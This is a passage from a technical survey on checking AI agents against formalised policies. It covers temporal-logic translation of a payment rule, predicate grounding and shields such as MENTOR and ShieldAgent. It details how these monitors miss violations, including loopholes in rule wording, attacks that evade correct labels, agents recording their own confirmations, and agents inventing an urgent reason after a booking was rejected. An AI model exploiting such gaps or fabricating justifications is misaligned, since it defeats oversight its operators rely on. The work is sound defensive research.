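"Unless" usually means "if not", so the formula forbids unconfirmed transfers and leaves confirmed ones to other rules. But someone at the firm might read R1 as also permitting any transfer the user confirms. The difference matters if the firm later bans payments to a certain country. Under the first reading, the ban stops confirmed transfers too, but under the second it conflicts with R1 and the firm has to decide which rule takes priority.

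The word "new" causes a worse problem. So far a payee has counted as new if the firm has never paid the account. Under that definition, a single payment makes Harlow a known payee, and R1 stops applying. The agent could send Harlow one euro with the user's confirmation and then 50,000 euros without it. Even an unconfirmed payment would make the payee known, so one violation would exempt all later payments to the same account. The firm probably meant a payee that finance has not yet approved, which requires a different predicate.

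Suppose the firm adopts that definition. The formula still lets the agent reuse a confirmation. Once the user has confirmed 1,840 euros for Harlow, the agent can send that sum every day until finance approves the account. To make each confirmation good for one payment, the translator could write

G(transfer(*p*, *a*) ∧ new(*p*) → PREV(¬transfer(*p*, *a*) SINCE confirmed(*p*, *a*)))

where PREV means "at the previous position". The agent may now pay only if it has made no identical payment since the latest confirmation. This version has its own flaw. If the user approves two invoices for the same amount in a row, the agent can pay only one of them.

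The phrase "the payee and the amount" can also be mistranslated. A translator might write two predicates, confirmed_payee(*p*) and confirmed_amount(*a*). If the user then approved 1,840 euros for Harlow and 20,000 for a law firm, the agent could send Harlow 20,000 without violating the rule.

R1 gives no time limit, so the translator must either let confirmations never expire or invent a limit. R2 sets a 24-hour limit, but the 24 hours could start when the agent makes the call or when the bank moves the money.

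The scope of R3 is also unclear. It exempts the finance officer's transfers from R1 and doesn't mention R2. The temporal formula for R2 exempts these transfers from notice too, which is sensible but isn't in the text. The other half of that formula, G(notify → ONCE *u*), is stricter than the text. The only notices R2 forbids are those about confirmed transfers, but the formula also forbids the agent from reporting an unconfirmed payment to a known supplier.

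The answers to these questions depend on what the firm wants, so logical skill can't settle them. Writing the answers down correctly does take logical skill, and people often fail at that too.

### How often people and models get it wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people read and write LTL. They ran four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, and the team kept the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings. Three further groups then answered questions from this set, mostly about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. All 29 researchers who took part had prior exposure to LTL, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods.

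| Group | Wrong when writing a formula from English | Wrong when explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. Without G, a formula applies only to the first position in the trace. If R1 had no G, it would be true whatever the agent did later, because the agent starts by reading its inbox, which isn't a transfer. The checker would then never block anything.

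When reading, about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused "until" with "weak until". Ordinary "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually. If someone used it for R1, an agent that waited for an answer, never got one and never paid would violate the rule.

The error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already tripped people up. The researchers also wrote only 58 formulas. But the questions were about three lights, which are much simpler than a company manual. Some of the errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. For "Blue will turn on", the expected answer was that blue is on now or later, but some people wrote that it must switch from off to on.

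Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a planning language were semantically correct on one benchmark, citing figures from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). A planning language describes a starting state and a goal so that a program called a planner can work out the steps. The models translated English descriptions of tasks in three toy worlds, such as turning towers of blocks upside down. Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and the correct version into graphs and tested whether the graphs matched, so a translation could be correct even if it was written differently.

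GPT-4o, without training on the task, scored 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B scored highest, at 34.2%, after fine-tuning. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. About 70% of its answers were therefore solvable but wrong, and running a planner would not have revealed the mistake.

These figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate R1. Both models date from 2024, and the task was to describe planning problems, not norms. Many errors also came from the models adding object types that the given worlds didn't use, probably because public examples often include them. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the added types. The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning is more general. Dantas and colleagues also found it in translations into temporal logic, where over 90% of formulas had valid syntax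 but no study reported a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

### Testing the rules on example traces

MENTOR, the shield that treats a manual as a game between agent and environment, gets its rules from three language model agents. A translator turns the manual into formulas. A test-writer reads the manual, invents traces of tool calls and results, and labels each trace compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then applies the formulas to the traces and lists where they disagree with the labels. For each disagreement, the translator must either revise the formulas or contest the label by citing the manual. An arbiter settles any remaining dispute. This repeats until the formulas and labels agree or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

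Anand and colleagues varied the model that wrote the rules and measured how often agents then completed a task correctly in all three runs. The table shows the results for a set of office operations.

| Model that wrote the rules | Llama 3.1 as agent | Qwen3 as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen3.8 | 11% | 34% | 55% |
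| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 34% | 68% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the loop needs strong models. The office results support this, but the retail results are mixed. In retail, Qwen3 scored higher with Claude Sonnet's rules (46%) than with Opus 5's (39%), and Llama 3.1 scored only 9% with GPT-5.5's rules, compared with 28% with Opus 5's. The standard errors are around six percentage points, so some of these differences could be chance.

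Another comparison suggests that the loop itself may add little. Anand and colleagues used the loop to write rules in AgentSpec's language, and compared them with rules the same model wrote after seeing four or five test cases. Across the 16 combinations of four agents and four domains, the loop's rules did better in six, worse in seven and equally well in three. All these scores also depend on how agents react to being blocked, so they only indirectly measure whether the rules are right.

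Agreement with the tests is evidence that a formula is right, as Anand and colleagues say themselves, but it isn't proof. Suppose the test-writer produces three traces for R1:

- The user confirms a payment to Harlow, and the agent makes it. This is compliant.
- The agent pays Harlow without confirmation. This is a violation.
- The agent pays Harlow, and the user confirms afterwards. This is a violation.

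The formula with *p* and *a* gives the right verdict on all three, but so does a formula that lets any confirmation cover any payment. To tell them apart, the test-writer needs a trace in which the user confirms a payment to Harlow and the agent pays someone else. The looser formula is easy to write by mistake in MENTOR's language, because declaring that a predicate concerns a payee doesn't restrict it to calls about that payee. The translator must write the comparison explicitly. In the main experiments Claude Opus 5 ran the whole loop, including writing both the rules and the tests, and a model that omits the case of other payees from a rule may also omit it from the tests.

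More tests help, but no finite number can guarantee that a formula is correct. If the longest test has *n* steps, a formula could pass every test by matching the correct one on all runs of up to *n* steps, yet allow everything in longer runs.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a similar loop in which a generator writes Cedar policies from the agent's prompt, tool descriptions and policy documents, and a critic reviews them. On the benchmark MedAgentBench, they look at how much of the source text the policies cover. This can reveal a sentence that the translator skipped, which tests may miss if the test-writer skipped it too, but it doesn't show whether the rule written for a sentence is correct.

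### Generated checkers that reject valid work

Some developers skip logical formulas and generate ordinary code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues compile policy documents into code that guards each tool in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how such code can go wrong in *VerifierBench*. They had 19 models write checkers for 222 agent tasks. Each model saw the task's instructions and environment, and could test its checker on solutions it made up. They then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the checker.

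Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. More reasoning effort changed its score by only about one point. Averaged over the models, the checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to examine tool calls, but 27.7% when they had to judge interactions with an environment or its final state.

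In one banking task, Astra's checker had a list of permitted tools that left out a query for a customer's past disputes. The task allowed this query, which only reads data, but the checker treated it as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a retail task, a checker identified office items using keywords that didn't cover headphones, so it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

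Yin and colleagues examined 16 checkers with unjustified conditions like these to find out why the models' own tests had missed them. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that the condition happened to allow. In the other eight, it had submitted the checker even though no valid solution had passed in its tests. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

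The checkers in VerifierBench check whether an agent has completed a task, which is harder than enforcing a prohibition. R1 only has to describe the forbidden transfers, and the agent may do anything else. The acceptance rates therefore don't apply to norm checkers in general. The missing query is more relevant to systems that block any action no rule permits, such as Progent and AgenticRei.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every case they processed. A firm would notice such a checker the first morning it was used, but a rule that blocked only an unusual kind of valid payment could go unnoticed for months.

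Checkers written by hand can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their 267 original tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks, including 35 where the official grader counted skipped tests as passed. Anand and colleagues found that another benchmark's grader never read the arguments of tool calls. In that benchmark's patient-intake tasks, 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful had registered a patient with details that didn't match what the agent had looked up.

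Mutation testing can expose weak tests. The tester changes one condition in a checker and sees whether any test's verdict changes. Yin and colleagues used it to screen the official graders. For R1, the firm could delete the comparison between the confirmed payee and the actual one. The verdicts on the three traces above would stay the same, so the firm would know it needs a test with two payees.

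### Comparing several translations

If several models translate the same text independently, a solver can check whether the results are logically equivalent. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that does this when it checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Language models first turn the policy into logical rules. Three models then separately translate each answer into a premise and a conclusion, such as "the flight was cancelled" and "the passenger is entitled to a refund". The service approves the answer only if the three translations agree and the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules.

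The team tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, and compared it with a panel of three language models that approved an answer only if all three judged it valid.

| Method | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Three translations | 10 | 169 |
| One translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language models as judges | 30 | 366 |

An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness for the version with three translations, which they define as

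soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

The figure is correct, since the service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved only 14.9% of the valid answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Compared with a single translation, redundancy removed almost two thirds of the wrong approvals and almost half of the correct ones. An and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff for regulated industries, because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. The tradeoff would be harder to accept in a shield that stopped five out of six legitimate payments.

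The redundancy also covers only the answers. The service translated each policy once, and nobody reviewed the resulting rules before this test. If a rule is wrong, the solver will still compare the answer with it, even if all three models agree about the answer.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, checks the rules themselves, using two Texas legal codes. A model formalises a statement, translates the formula back into English and formalises the result again. A solver then compares the two formulas, and if they differ, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. Agreement counts as evidence that the first formula was faithful, but some errors can survive the round trip. For example, if the model omits the payee from the confirmation in R1, the back-translation might be "no transfer to a new payee before the user has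 confirmed a payment", which leads back to the same wrong formula.

### What a solver can settle

A solver can prove that a set of rules is consistent, meaning that at least one possible situation satisfies them all. Checking for consistency catches some translation errors. An and colleagues describe an airline policy that first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The model translated both parts as absolute rules. When someone asked about a passenger the airline had refused to board, the solver identified the two rules as contradictory. A model could make the same mistake with R1 and R3.

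The solver found this error only because the model had translated the exceptions. Without them, the remaining rules would have been consistent but would have denied refunds to people who were owed them. R1 without its G is also consistent, as is a rule that requires the agent to pay strangers. The solver receives only the formulas, so someone has to check whether each rule matches what its author intended.

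A solver can make this comparison easier, though, by finding a case on which two candidate formulas differ. For the two readings of R2, it would produce a transfer to a new payee that the finance officer ordered and the user didn't confirm. The firm can then say whether the agent should notify finance in that case, without reading any temporal logic. The Amazon service similarly uses a solver to generate test cases from the rules, and it also displays the rules in plain English using fixed templates.

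After people spent several hours revising the airline's rules with these tools, correct approvals on a set of 62 tests rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The revisers had already seen about two thirds of the tests, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. They also found gaps in the policy that only the airline could fill. For example, the policy offers a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight anyway can claim it.

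## Deciding whether a predicate is true of a situation

Even if the firm has a correct formula for R1, the engine needs to be told whether the payee is new and whether the user confirmed the payment. The engine derives its verdict exactly from those values, but many of the values are judgements. This is the grounding gap, and it means that a norm checker can guarantee a correct verdict only if every predicate value is correct.

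### Reading, computing and judging

Some predicates need almost no judgement. The amount of a transfer is an argument of the tool call, so a checker can read it there. The checker will get the amount wrong only if someone has misunderstood a convention, for example by treating cents as euros.

Other predicates depend on the history of the run. To decide whether a payee is known, Kekatos and colleagues search the earlier messages for "recipient" or "sender", followed by a colon and a string shaped like an international account number. The payee is known if their number appears in one of these matches. The search is exact, but it treats a text pattern as evidence of past dealings. It would miss a supplier whose number was listed under "beneficiary", and anyone who can add a correctly formatted line to the record can make an account known.

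The hardest predicates to decide depend on the meaning of free text, such as whether a request is urgent, a document is confidential or a person has consented. When Kekatos and colleagues looked for user approvals in the 483 STAC attacks, the number they found depended on the method. Tool names suggested an approval in six attacks. A loose keyword search of the users' messages found approvals in 70 attacks, and a stricter search for phrases that grant permission found them in 39. Only three attacks had an approval before the harmful step, when it could have mattered.

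### Clear cases and disputed ones

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, illustrated this problem with a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

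The word "confirmed" in R1 also has a penumbra. "Yes, send Harlow 1,840 euros" is clearly a confirmation. "Pay last week's invoices" is a disputed case, and so is a thumbs-up in reply to a list of five invoices. The formula needs a true or false value for each, so somebody has to decide which disputed cases count as confirmation. That may be whoever writes the keyword list or the instructions for a labeler, and the firm may never learn what they decided. A more accurate labeler doesn't solve this problem, because in a disputed case there may be no agreed answer for it to match.

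Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that a rule's application can be in doubt even in core cases. He asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose hardly seems to cover it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

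Fuller's example has parallels in the office. R1 exists to keep money from going to strangers, but if the firm opens a savings account, that account is clearly a new payee. The checker would block a harmless transfer, which the user could release with one message. It is worse if a thief takes over an old supplier's account, since the payee is clearly not new and R1 doesn't apply. Correct grounding would not help in either case, because the predicate is only a substitute for what the firm cares about.

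### How errors combine

If a checker grounds each of *n* predicates correctly with probability *a*, and the errors are independent, the probability that all the values are correct is *a*ⁿ. For five predicates at 95% accuracy, this is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

For ten predicates it is about 0.60.

A labeler's errors are seldom independent. One misleading email could make it wrong about both the user's confirmation and the finance officer's order. For five predicates, each labeled with 95% accuracy, the chance that all five labels are correct ranges from 75% if errors never coincide to 95% if they always do.

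A wrong predicate value doesn't always change the verdict. R1 forbids a call only if four conditions all hold: the call is a transfer, the payee is new, the user has not confirmed, and the finance officer has not ordered the payment. The table assumes independent errors, 95% accuracy for each predicate, and a transfer that the officer did not order.

| Actual situation | What produces a wrong verdict | Probability |
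|---|---|---|
| New payee, unconfirmed | any error | 18.5% |
| New payee, confirmed | an error about the confirmation alone | 4.3% |
| Known payee, confirmed | errors about both the payee and the confirmation, and no others | 0.2% |

The checker would therefore miss almost a fifth of violations while blocking few legitimate payments. Each exemption the firm adds to R1 creates another way for the checker to miss a violation.

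Temporal rules can also preserve an error. The operator ONCE keeps a confirmation on record for the rest of the run. If a labeler wrongly reports a confirmation in 1% of messages, the chance of at least one false confirmation after 20 messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. This is a good reason to tie each confirmation to a payee and an amount, because a false confirmation then does harm only if it matches a transfer the agent later makes.

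### Keywords and class tags

Of the ways to ground a predicate, keyword matching takes the least computation. Kekatos and colleagues used it to replay recorded runs through MonPoly. Their program searches the name of each tool the agent called for fragments from fixed lists. Names that contain "delete" or "purge" count as destructive, and names that contain "wire" or "purchase" count as financial. Other lists cover removing protections, sending data out, and operating devices or changing settings. A separate list, with words such as "confirm" and "consent", identifies approvals.

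Chain 395 from STAC, in which the agent asks for confirmation of a deletion and then deletes, shows what survives this process. Only the calls to `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete` match a list, and they become the log that MonPoly reads:

```
@309 approval(395)
@310 destructive(395)
```

The number 395 identifies the chain, not the database entry, so the log doesn't show what the user approved or what the agent deleted. It also doesn't show the user's answer, so a call to `confirm_for_deletion` would count as an approval even if the user had refused. Because the log contains an approval, MonPoly reports nothing, although the deletion is the harmful last step of an attack.

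Kekatos and colleagues tested the lists on 54 tools that they had labelled by hand without looking at the monitor's results. The program assigned 30 risk classes, of which 27 were right, a precision of 0.90. The hand labels contained 32 classes, so its recall was 0.84. Its main answer matched the label exactly for 47 tools, or 87.0%. However, 20 of the 54 tools only read data, and the program excludes these by prefixes such as `get_` and `list_`. If it got all 20 right, it matched 27 of the other 34, or 79%.

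The team had already repaired the lists by then. An early version included the fragment "ack" to match acknowledgements, but "ack" also occurs in "slack", so 595 calls that added people to Slack or removed them counted as approvals. Each one suppressed every later rule in its run. The fragment "transaction" had caused tools for looking up past payments to count as payments. Fixing that mistake raised precision from 0.84 to 0.90.

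More accurate typing caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the program's answers for the 54 tools with the hand labels, the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that the rules flagged rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged rose from 29.3% to 43.9%. In another test, the team ignored every tool that matched more than one risk class. This lowered the original shares slightly, to 69.0% and 26.0%, and reduced detection on STAC from 71.8% to 61.7%. The rules are crude, because they flag any risky type of action without an approval, and the keyword errors had partly hidden this by leaving some risky tools unrecognised.

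Class hierarchies, such as those in AgenticRei, let one rule cover many kinds of data, but they depend on every item being tagged correctly. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested whether correct tags would be enough. In their simulation, an agent arranged medical evacuations while monitors checked locations, timing and the content of text. When the team replaced the text monitor with correct labels for the records, three of nine attacks still succeeded. One type of attack used a summary that was supposedly free of personal details but still identified casualties. Nobody could have tagged the summary in advance, because the agent had not yet written it. In another type, a cargo manifest had a harmless entry in its cargo field and mentioned ammunition only in the accompanying text.

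Correct labels did stop all the attacks in a simpler test about handling personal data. The team designed its own attacks for all these tests, so the proportions are weak evidence about real attacks. But the case of the new summary applies to any agent that writes documents.

### Labeler models

A labeler can deal with wording that no keyword list anticipates. MENTOR, the shield that turns a manual into a game, uses one at two points. Before the agent's first call, the labeler converts the user's request into an artificial tool call. For the trip from Toronto to Chicago, this is

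```
request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)
```

The formal specification lists the arguments and gives a plain-English instruction for extracting each one. When a tool later returns free text, such as the result of the distance check, the labeler chooses one label, or none, from a short list in the specification. After that, an ordinary program applies the rules.

A labeler that relies on the agent's own text can be misled by it. In tests by Anand and colleagues, agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason after a business-class booking was rejected. MENTOR determines urgency from the user's request, so an agent can't change the label by claiming that the trip is urgent.

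Anand and colleagues compared eight labelers on two sets of tasks. In the first, Sneaky Sasquatch, the agent treats patients and may have to check the inventory before it gives someone food. The second consists of retail tasks. The table shows, for five of the labelers, how often the agent completed a task correctly in all three runs.

| Labeler | Sasquatch, Qwen3 as agent | Sasquatch, Gemma 4 as agent | Retail, Qwen3 as agent | Retail, Gemma 4 as agent |
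|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% | 39% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68% | 60% | 44% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 7% | 42% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2% | 9% | 40% | 25% |

On the Sasquatch tasks, every open-weight model without fine-tuning did very badly as a labeler. In the main experiments, the same two agents without a shield completed 33% and 23% of these tasks correctly in all five runs, a harder standard. A shield with a poor labeler was therefore much worse than no shield. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference, and most of the gaps were within the margin of error. A firm would have to test a labeler on its own rules, because success in one workplace is weak evidence of success in another.

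These scores measure how many tasks were completed, so they don't show how often the labels were correct. The preparation of the fine-tuned model gives a rough idea of how stable the labels are. Anand and colleagues had a model reword 160 real examples three times each and asked GPT-4.1 to label the results. They kept the 441 of 480 rewordings (92%) that received the same label as the original. Some of the other 39 may have changed the meaning, but even a few per cent of inconsistent labels would matter for a predicate that determines whether money leaves the firm.

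Cost is a small obstacle. Labeling a test case with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents, and GPT-4.1 mini cost about a fifth of that. The fine-tuned model has four billion parameters and can run on a firm's own hardware without a fee per call. It was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so it may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes.

### ShieldAgent

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, March 2025) gives language models a larger role. It uses them to write the rules and ground the predicates, then weighs the rules against each other to reach a verdict.

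GPT-4o first splits documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook into separate policies, each with its definitions, scope and source. It then translates each policy into temporal-logic rules. One rule from the handbook of the software company GitLab is

confidential ∧ ¬authorised → ¬delete

which forbids deleting confidential data without authorisation. In repeated rounds, GPT-4o makes vague rules more concrete, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. To find vague rules, the system looks for predicates whose wording closely resembles that of many others. A person can review the result. The system then groups the rules by action, so that a deletion triggers only the rules that bear on deletions.

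When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and plans how to determine whether each predicate is true. It can search the record of the run, ask a model a yes-or-no question, or send content to a moderation service. Two small models are fine-tuned to handle the searches and the yes-or-no questions. ShieldAgent continues until every predicate in the rules has a value. Program code then checks which rules the action would break.

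A broken rule doesn't automatically lead to a block. Each rule *r* has a weight θᵣ, and the system calculates a probability for the action, given the predicate values:

P(action) = (1/Z) exp(Σ θᵣ · [*r* is satisfied])

The bracket is 1 if the rule is satisfied and 0 if it is not, so satisfying heavier rules makes an action more probable. Z is a constant that scales the probabilities. The system calculates the same quantity for not taking the action, and counts the action as safe only if

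P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

The user chooses the threshold ε, and a higher value makes the system stricter. Chen and colleagues compare the two options because a fixed limit on P(action) alone could produce many false alarms.

Suppose the agent wants to delete a confidential file without authorisation, and only the GitLab rule applies. If the rule's weight is 2, deleting the file contributes exp(0) = 1 and keeping it contributes exp(2) ≈ 7.4. Normalising these values gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so a threshold of −0.5 blocks the deletion. If the weight is 1, the difference is −0.46, and the same threshold allows the deletion even though the rule forbids it and every predicate value is correct.

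Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some may be wrong, and enforcing all of them absolutely would block too much. They learn the weights from runs labelled safe or unsafe. Other rules state facts, for example that private data belongs to GitLab's "red" category, and are meant to compensate for wrong predicate values. In the published formula, however, such a rule doesn't mention the action, so it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and can't change which is larger.

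To test the system, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from 960 instructions in six web environments, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. They collected safe runs from an agent that followed the policies, and unsafe runs by attacking the agent through its memory or altered web pages. People checked the labels and the list of violated policies for each run. The paper describes the benchmark as 3,110 unsafe runs in one place and as 3,110 runs, half of them safe, in another. The table averages the results for the two kinds of attack.

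| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Rule recall | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 32.5 |

Rule recall is the share of violated rules that a method identifies, so it differs from the detection rate. ShieldAgent's rule recall was 90.1%, well above the 72.0% that GPT-4o achieved by going through the rules one at a time, and it also raised fewer false alarms. Splitting a policy into small questions and letting a program combine the answers seems to work better than asking a model for a verdict.

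The benchmark favors the system because Chen and colleagues designed each attack to violate at least one policy they had already extracted. The results therefore don't show what happens when extraction misses a policy.

ShieldAgent also checked a live agent's actions step by step and gave it feedback. On GitLab, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. The highest share was 80.5%, on a map service. ShieldAgent did better than the other methods in all six environments, but between a fifth and half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

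### What stays formal

Even when a model assigns the truth values, the rules are explicit, so the firm can read and amend them, and the same values always produce the same verdict. A model that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no record of these values, but if a checker logs them, an auditor can trace a wrong verdict to a particular mistake, such as marking "authorised" as true when nobody had given permission.

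The firm can no longer be sure that the same run will always receive the same verdict, because the model may label it differently next time. It also has no guarantee about what the agent does in the world, unless someone can limit the labeler's errors. MENTOR still guarantees that a call will not run if the recorded values show that it breaks a rule, at least for the rules it can check before the call. ShieldAgent does not provide this guarantee when its threshold allows some violations.

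Probabilities can also serve a different purpose. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use them to predict violations before they happen. Domain experts choose a set of predicates, and the system describes each situation by their truth values:

*s* = (φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ), where each φ is 0 or 1

For a household robot, the predicates might be "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". ProbGuard counts how often each combination of values followed another in past runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, or about 17%. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to estimate the chance that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold.

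In household tests, prompting the robot to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robot still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without a monitor. The system learns the frequencies but not the predicates, so it depends on correct grounding. If one predicate has the wrong value, the system predicts from the wrong state. The number of possible states doubles with each added predicate, so ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states, and past runs may contain few examples of most of them.

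### When the checker cannot tell

In a survey of norm monitoring, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish monitors that make errors from monitors that are correct about what they observe but can't observe everything. A labeler that mistakes a joke for consent makes an error. If a firm's users confirm payments by telephone, its checker can't observe the confirmations, because the calls aren't recorded in the trace.

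The simplest way to handle a missing value is to treat it as false. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues do this when a predicate refers to something that doesn't exist yet. Under R1, if the value of "confirmed" is missing, the checker blocks the transfer, which is safe. But an outage in the transaction database would make "new" false for every payee, and R1 would stop applying. The firm could avoid this by writing the rule with "known" in place of "new", so that a missing value leads to a block.

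A more careful checker uses three values: true, false and unknown. A statement whose parts are joined by "and" is false if any part is false, and unknown if no part is false but at least one is unknown. For example, R1 doesn't forbid a transfer to a known payee, whether or not the user confirmed it. If all the other conditions for a violation hold but the confirmation is unknown, the verdict is unknown. The checker therefore needs to ask the user only when the answer could change the verdict.

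Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues use four values that also separate firm evidence from guesses. In order of increasing severity, they are satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The final verdict is the most severe one that any monitor returns, and a monitor that relies on a guess can return only a "presumably" value. The operator decides whether a presumed violation leads to a refusal or to a question for a person. In the evacuation tests, one of the nine attacks involved a record with no official marking, which only a word list flagged as sensitive. Under the cautious setting, the system refused the attack, and under the other it referred the attack to a person. It refused none of the nine harmless runs under either setting. The word list has no measured error rate, so "presumably" means only that a listed word appeared.

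These extra values help only if the grounding step can report that a predicate's value is unknown. MENTOR's labeler may return no label for a tool's output, but ShieldAgent's procedure continues until every predicate has a value. If a labeler is wrong but has high confidence, it still returns true or false, and the logic can't detect the mistake.

Asking a person can also make a hard predicate easy to check. If the user has to press a button beside the words "Pay Harlow 1,840 euros", the checker can read the confirmation from a structured record instead of interpreting a message. The firm's own software should create that record. In Agent-C's tests the agent recorded confirmations itself, so the record showed only that the agent claimed to have received confirmation.

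If nobody can supply the missing fact, the firm can change the norm. Suppose two runs produce the same trace, but the user approved the payment by telephone in only one of them. A program that reads only the trace can't tell them apart, so it must flag both or neither, and if it flags both, it catches the violation but also flags a compliant run. Under a more lenient norm, the program would flag a trace only if every run that could have produced it is a violation. It would still catch a transfer that went out one second after the invoice arrived, before anyone could have telephoned.

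*Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to take an ideal norm and compute an approximation that a given monitor can check perfectly. The approximation is optimal in that no other would miss fewer violations of the ideal norm. This standard makes sense only for approximations that don't flag compliant runs, because a norm that flagged every run would miss no violations.

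A firm may prefer to err in the other direction and accept only written confirmations. It would then block some payments that users had approved by telephone. But it could tell its staff about the new requirement, and the checker could apply it without guessing. This works for R1 because the firm wrote the rule. The firm can't rewrite a statute or a customer contract this way, so for those norms it needs better records or a person to decide the unclear cases.

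## False alarms and what they cost

A firm that accepts only written confirmations will block some payments that its users approved by telephone. Whether the firm can tolerate these false alarms depends on how often they occur and how much harm each one does.

### Five generic rules on recorded runs

When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs through a temporal-logic monitor, they used five generic rules, one for each class of risky action, such as deleting things or committing money. Each rule requires an earlier approval, as in

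G(financial(*x*) → ONCE approved(*x*))

A run counts as flagged if any of the five rules fires.

| Recorded runs | Detection rate | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483) | no harmless runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

For AgentDojo, the detection rate covers only successful attacks, and the 95% interval for the benign firing rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. Across recordings of 22 models, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and benign firing from 16.7% to 34.8%. On R-Judge, the rules barely separate unsafe records from safe ones because the rules check only types of action, while most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as leaked private information or bad advice.

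The AgentDojo average hides large differences between kinds of work.

| AgentDojo tasks | Detection rate | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, both the user's task and the attack involve sending money. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill and it does, the rule fires because the trace contains no approval, just as it would for a transfer to an attacker. None of the AgentDojo traces contain approvals, so each rule amounts to a ban on one type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts, which means temporal logic contributes nothing to these figures.

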